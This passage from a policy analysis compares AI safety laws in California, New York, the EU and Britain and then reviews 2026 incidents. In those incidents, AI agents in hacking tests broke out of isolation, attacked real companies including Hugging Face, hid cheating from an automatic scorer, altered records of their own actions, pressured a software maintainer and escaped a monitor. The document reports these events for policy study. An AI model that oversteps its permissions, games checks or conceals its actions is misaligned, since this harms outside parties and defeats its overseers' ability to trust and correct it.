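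Existing evidence best supports the first two cases. GAO's investigators obtained plans for attacks on substations from two chatbots. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people approved the important steps, although Claude did most of the work. A prosecutor might argue that two minutes of review is not *meaningful* oversight, and a court could agree. Under the plainer reading, though, an attack falls outside the definition when the attacker stays in charge, even if the model did 90% of the work.

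SB 53 also might not cover the risk from the chatbots in GAO's test, because it excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from another source. Those chatbots mainly saved time in assembling existing information, and the law doesn't make clear whether the exclusion covers that kind of help.

Measuring the harm can also be difficult. Suppose an unsupervised agent causes a blackout that costs businesses $3 billion in lost sales, destroys $300 million of equipment and food, and kills or seriously injures 30 people. It would be one of the most expensive cyberattacks in American history. But property damage is below $1 billion and the number of victims is below the threshold, so the attack would not qualify unless a court counted lost sales as lost property. Twenty attacks that each did $100 million of damage would not qualify either if they counted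 as separate incidents.

The attack is still illegal, because sabotage and hacking are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. The definition determines which dangers a developer must assess beforehand and explain to the public. A company can choose to cover supervised attacks as well, but California couldn't penalise it for leaving them out.

#### The bill that named infrastructure

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered hacking by an AI model whether or not a person was supervising it. The bill's critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The bill less clearly covered a plan for physical sabotage, but it also had a general category for other harms of similar severity.

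SB 1047 would also have required more of developers, including the ability to shut a model down, annual outside audits and, most importantly, a judgement that release posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost without considering where people used them. He argued that this could create false confidence while smaller, specialised models were just as dangerous.

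Governor Newsom's objection to selecting models by computing power had a point for infrastructure, since a modest program that sets the chlorine dose in a town's water may matter more to the town than the best chatbot. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power. The larger change was that SB 1047 would have banned some releases, while SB 53 requires developers to explain their decisions and report what goes wrong but lets them decide whether to release a model.

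### New York's RAISE Act

New York made a similar retreat with a single law. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in 2026.

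The amended act has no ban on release. It follows California's definitions closely, so it has much the same gaps in covering attacks on the grid. Fines are now up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a stricter deadline than California's. The act also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

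Because two large states use the same definitions, developers don't have to write two different safety plans, and other states can copy the definitions more easily. Any mistake in the definitions spreads too. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage such laws with an executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, according to 高. But an executive order can't repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

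### The European Union's rules

The EU has the strictest rules in force. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

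The code's description of cyber offence covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It doesn't exclude attacks that a person supervises. In Europe, developers must therefore consider the second case in the table above, which California's definition probably misses. Physical sabotage with a chatbot's help is not among the four risks, but the code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks.

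After a serious incident, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Fast reporting is most useful where other operators can still protect themselves. A power company that hears on the second day how an agent got into its neighbour's network may have time to close the same route. The deadlines do not rank the harms by severity, since a death has a longer deadline than a stolen model.

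The two-day deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be long after the power went out. Because victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI, the deadline will work best when the developer finds the misuse in its own records, as Anthropic did in 2025. The deadline can do little about attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

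| | Executive Order 14409 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on developers? | No | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, though signing the code is optional |
| Who tests the model? | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer | The developer | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test |
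| First report of a serious incident | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The Commission has much greater powers than CAISSI, but to use them well it needs people who can judge whether a developer's tests were any good. The code eases this problem by requiring developers to use independent evaluators in most cases. Exceptions include cases where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Because there are so few specialists in biological and cyber testing, developers may have reason to use the second exception often.

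### Britain's tests without a law

Britain has the opposite combination, a well-funded testing institute and no law that makes developers submit their models to it. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

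AISI has so far had access to the leading models without a law requiring it. It tested Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their developers' cooperation, and it published results that the companies might have preferred to announce themselves. Companies also benefit from the testing, because AISI's staff have expertise and secret information that most companies lack. A legal duty might make the relationship worse if lawyers began to supervise discussions that engineers now have freely with each other.

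When testing is voluntary, a developer can withdraw its cooperation at the worst moment. A company that expected a bad result just before an important launch could give AISI less time or an older version of the model. Britain also depends on the US government's consent, since nearly all the companies it tests are American. If the US government limited what they could share abroad, a British law might not restore access. This is one argument for seeking an international agreement before legislating, though it also gives ministers a reason to keep waiting.

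### What Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

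Several bills are ready for reintroduction. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House concerns frontier models directly. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the AI Civil Rights Act, which is mainly about discrimination, would require evaluations of certain systems before deployment. Representative Obernolte's bill to write CAISSI into law would make the centre's position more secure, though it wouldn't by itself increase its funding. In August, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it judged models and called for a public framework set by law.

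The companies disagree about what such a law should contain. 高 describes their positions:

- Anthropic wants mandatory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. It opposes any federal law that overrides state laws with something weaker.
- OpenAI wants one national standard in place of state laws. It would first have states such as California, New York and Illinois adopt similar rules, which Congress could then make national.
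- Google proposes an independent body, supported by the industry and overseen by the government, to verify voluntary audits.
- Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models, which they say increase competition and help defenders.

The dispute over state laws may be harder to settle than the one over testing. A national standard would spare companies from following fifty sets of rules, but a weak one could replace the only binding duties in the United States. Legislators could avoid this by setting a federal minimum that states may exceed, but that would give up the uniformity OpenAI wants.

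A law that requires testing would also have to specify who runs the tests. Congress could choose the NSA, which can assess hacking but has no particular expertise in disease, or CAISI, whose mandate covers both. If it chose CAISI without raising the centre's $10 million budget, the centre would have to rely heavily on tests that the companies designed and ran.

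## What does the official ranking leave out?

Official lists of AI risks mostly concern people who use AI to do harm. In 2026, however, AI agents in safety tests broke into real companies' systems without being told to attack those companies. The American testing centre's mandate covers hacking but does not mention loss of control. Critics say that governments pay too little attention to military AI, personal data, manipulation, discrimination and concentrated power. Others think officials exaggerate the catastrophic risks.

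### The incidents of 2026

In the largest case, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models.

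OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes their findings. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. The agents could already produce answers to the test by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide the cheating from it. Early accounts had said they wanted the answers. The agents also altered records of their own actions.

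OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer whose data might be at risk. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. It now isolates models under test more strictly and monitors agents' actions and written reasoning more closely.

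The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a smaller case in its own testing. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

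In the most serious sequence of actions, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented online identities to pressure a maintainer, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. Its staff must now justify giving a test internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

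Anthropic reported four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
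- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July. In August it discovered the fourth, which dated from January. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The company has notified everyone affected, added live monitoring and set stricter rules for outside partners. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

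According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta disclosed a similar case in which a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a flaw at another company. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, most of them much less publicised. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the background.

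### Hacking or loss of control?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes the incidents mainly to human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replied in effect that the agents had chosen routes their operators had not authorised. He told Stokel-Walker that attacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

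Mitchell's view fits some of the details. Anthropic never told Claude which systems it could attack, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Some of AISI's instructions also wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic's experiments are also evidence against a purely operational explanation. In July the company said Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and now describes the behaviour as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

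None of these incidents meets the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that no one has a clear way to regain control. AISI ended its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, although the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's case comes closest to the broader meaning, in which operators cannot readily stop the system. The company could not stop the attack because it had not noticed it, and after it deleted an earlier version of the message board, the agents built another.

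The incidents are therefore both cyberattacks and early, limited failures of control. OpenAI drew separate lessons for security and alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four cases. But the independent investigators of the OpenAI case think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

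An agency that tests only hacking ability could misjudge which model is more dangerous to run. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one test, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, so it would rate no safer on a test of ability alone. These rates come from a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world.

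An agency responsible only for loss of control might be able to explain why an agent acted, but it would need security specialists to trace the intrusion and warn the victims. AISI has both kinds of specialist and is using both to examine its incident.

A government test shortly before release could have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that led it was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. METR wants companies to keep logs of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. That would give agencies evidence about behaviour inside the companies, whichever risks their mandates specify.

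### How experts rank the risks

The most detailed recent ranking is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each person estimated how much harm a risk would do over the next five years, but only for risks within their expertise.

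The table shows the specialists' average estimate of the chance of a *catastrophic* outcome, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. It includes the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment, the study's category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

| Risk | Chance with no new measures (95% interval) | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
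|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The result supports the official concern with hacking and weapons, which were also the most common choice when everyone picked their three greatest concerns (26.8%). But concentration of power was close behind on both measures (23.5% on the second), and the American testing mandate doesn't mention it. The intervals overlap so much that the exact order means little.

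The study cannot show whether hacking or biology should come first because it puts them in one category, along with autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with that category and with loss of control, since it covers harm from misuse, misaligned AI or accidents. The threshold also equates a financial loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, so two specialists could give the same percentage while imagining very different disasters.

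The probabilities may be too high. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating those risks as independent, which would imply about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody estimated the combined chance. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, though the survey ended before Mythos and the incidents of 2026.

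### The case for putting loss of control first

Unlike misuse, which requires someone who wants to do harm, an agent can take harmful, unauthorised actions while doing ordinary work for a well-meaning user. Even if such actions are rare per task, they could become common as companies use more agents. To take invented numbers, if companies ran 10 million long tasks a day and an agent took a harmful, unauthorised action in one out of every 100,000, there would be 100 such actions a day.

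Loss of control can also weaken the defences against other risks. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted misbehaviour this severe either. If developers can't rely on their tests and monitors, they will also find it harder to show that a model won't help a hacker or a terrorist.

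Hobbhahn pointed out that AI companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this behaviour and still have not managed to. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning that might be the last. On this view, governments should act while agents still leave records that people can read, since a more capable agent might hide its actions better.

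The incidents are strong evidence for adding loss of control to official lists, but weaker evidence for ranking it first. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agents in both companies' cases were trying to complete assigned tests rather than pursue goals of their own. The known damage was also small compared with that of deliberate attacks such as the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. The case for ranking loss of control first depends mainly on what much more capable agents might do, and the incidents are only indirect evidence of that.

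### Military AI and personal data

Researchers at the AI Now Institute argue that the focus on CBRN weapons diverts attention from AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and choosing targets. A targeting system that misidentifies someone could kill a person today, while a biological attack planned with AI is still hypothetical. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they would be regulating their own armed forces.

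The same critics see personal data in commercial models as a security problem. A model can memorise details about real people from its training data or infer them from other information. A hostile intelligence service that could extract those details might use them to identify or locate soldiers and officials. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not prevent this.

AI researchers care about personal data too, though not necessarily for military reasons. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 65% of those in a University College London survey named the use of personal data without consent as a possible harm of AI, while 59% named cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues' weapons category is less useful for understanding military AI because it doesn't separate a government's autonomous weapons from a terrorist's use of a chatbot.

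Testing for biological risk does not by itself prevent work on military AI, and a virologist at a testing institute could do little to help audit targeting software. The more serious problem is that the NSA both uses frontier models and judges them. Adding military AI to a testing centre's list would not remove that conflict of interest, so legislators or another independent body would have to examine how the government uses the technology.

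### Manipulation, discrimination and concentrated power

People who rank these harms higher can point to recorded incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with the harms recorded in a public database of AI incidents. Malicious use accounted for more than 22% of recorded harms but only 4% of the risks that developers described. Most of the malicious use was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up 15% of all recorded harms.

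A count of incidents doesn't measure severity, since a fake video and a hospital shutdown might each be one entry. It also depends on what people notice and report. Discrimination may be especially easy to miss, because someone rejected for a job by an automated system may never learn why. Still, the database weakens the idea that manipulation is a distant or minor concern.

Unlike the other risks, concentrated power can arise without anyone misusing a model or the model failing. A few companies could gain wealth and political influence because their AI works well, then use the money to build better models and extend their lead. Several specialists in the Delphi study thought technical safeguards could do little about this.

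Security policy can even concentrate power further. Restricting a powerful hacking model to selected organisations gives defenders time, but it also gives those organisations a tool that their smaller competitors lack. A government that leaves concentrated power off its list of priorities may never consider this effect.

### Are the catastrophic risks overstated?

Some critics object that the official lists are too alarming. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 3,718 answers to an open question in the UCL survey, which asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most:

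| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that most researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology and that governments should concentrate on harms the public already worries about. They also criticised surveys that ask experts for the probability of human extinction, because these questions hide uncertainty and exclude other ideas of risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported one critic's similar complaint that a 2023 survey drew attention away from urgent everyday problems.

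The 3% figure is the share of people who put existential risk first, so it leaves out anyone who takes that risk seriously but worries more about something else, such as jobs. In a smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about basic ideas in AI safety, though that doesn't prove that learning more would change their minds.

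The UCL survey is also dated. Researchers answered it in June and July 2024, before models that reason step by step came out and long before the incidents of 2026. Only about 8% of those invited responded. More importantly, the survey is stronger evidence against putting extinction first than against the official lists, because the most common answer was malicious use, which includes hacking.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people decide which catastrophes count as AI risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that some forecasters could hardly imagine a future catastrophe without AI among its causes. Others counted most non-AI causes as separate risks and so gave AI a smaller share. If AI helps a terrorist write one email before an attack that would have happened anyway, the two groups might classify the attack differently even if they agree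 on the facts.

### What a narrow remit can justify

Governments seldom defend their omissions at length, but their documents suggest why they focus on a few risks. A testing institute with a short list of risks can hire the right specialists, build good tests and compare models over time. If it also had to judge political speech, employment and fairness, it might do all of them badly and lose support at the next election.

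Expert opinion gives some support to the practical half of this argument. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to score areas of research on AI reliability and security by multiplying importance by the likelihood of progress. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests of dangerous capabilities. The political half has support from the United States, where testing for hacking and weapons continued after a change of president but official work on misinformation did not.

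The reply is most convincing for concentrated power. No laboratory test can show whether one company has too much influence, and competition authorities have better tools for judging that. Officials deciding who gets early access to a model should still consider how their choices affect competition.

The argument for leaving manipulation out is mainly political. Researchers can measure whether a model changes people's opinions, and the EU's code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. An American agency that assessed manipulation might face accusations of censorship and lose its other work. That may be a good reason to give the task to someone else, but not to leave it undone.

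The difficulty of testing is a poor reason to omit discrimination or personal data. A tester can submit two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or check whether a model will repeat a private address. Both tests are simpler than a laboratory trial with 153 people. Leaving these risks to civil rights and privacy regulators is reasonable where those regulators have the authority and staff to examine AI. The case for leaving a risk to others is weakest for military AI, because a body that tests only companies' models gives no assurance about what governments do with their own.

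In 2025 an official could have justified leaving out loss of control by arguing that the danger was too speculative to test. That argument no longer holds, because AISI has since counted unauthorised actions in an ordinary hacking test, and Anthropic has compared how often different models repeat them. A testing centre that already runs cyber ranges could record such actions at little extra cost, if it isolated the tests properly. The American testing centre wouldn't need a new mandate, because its current one mentions hacking and weapons only as examples.
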